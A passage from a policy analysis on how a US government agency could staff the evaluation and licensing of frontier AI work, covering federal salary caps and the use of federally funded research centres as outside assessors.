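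Hiring would be harder than finding the money. Ordinary federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000, far less than frontier developers pay their best researchers. The government could borrow experts at first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors of the government's classified hacking test. These centres already have technical staff, secure buildings and government contracts, and they do not depend on AI companies for funding. They would be less well prepared to judge recursive self-improvement, which has no agreed test. If an agency had to license such research before it had hired and trained its reviewers, it would have to hold up every application or approve work it did not understand.
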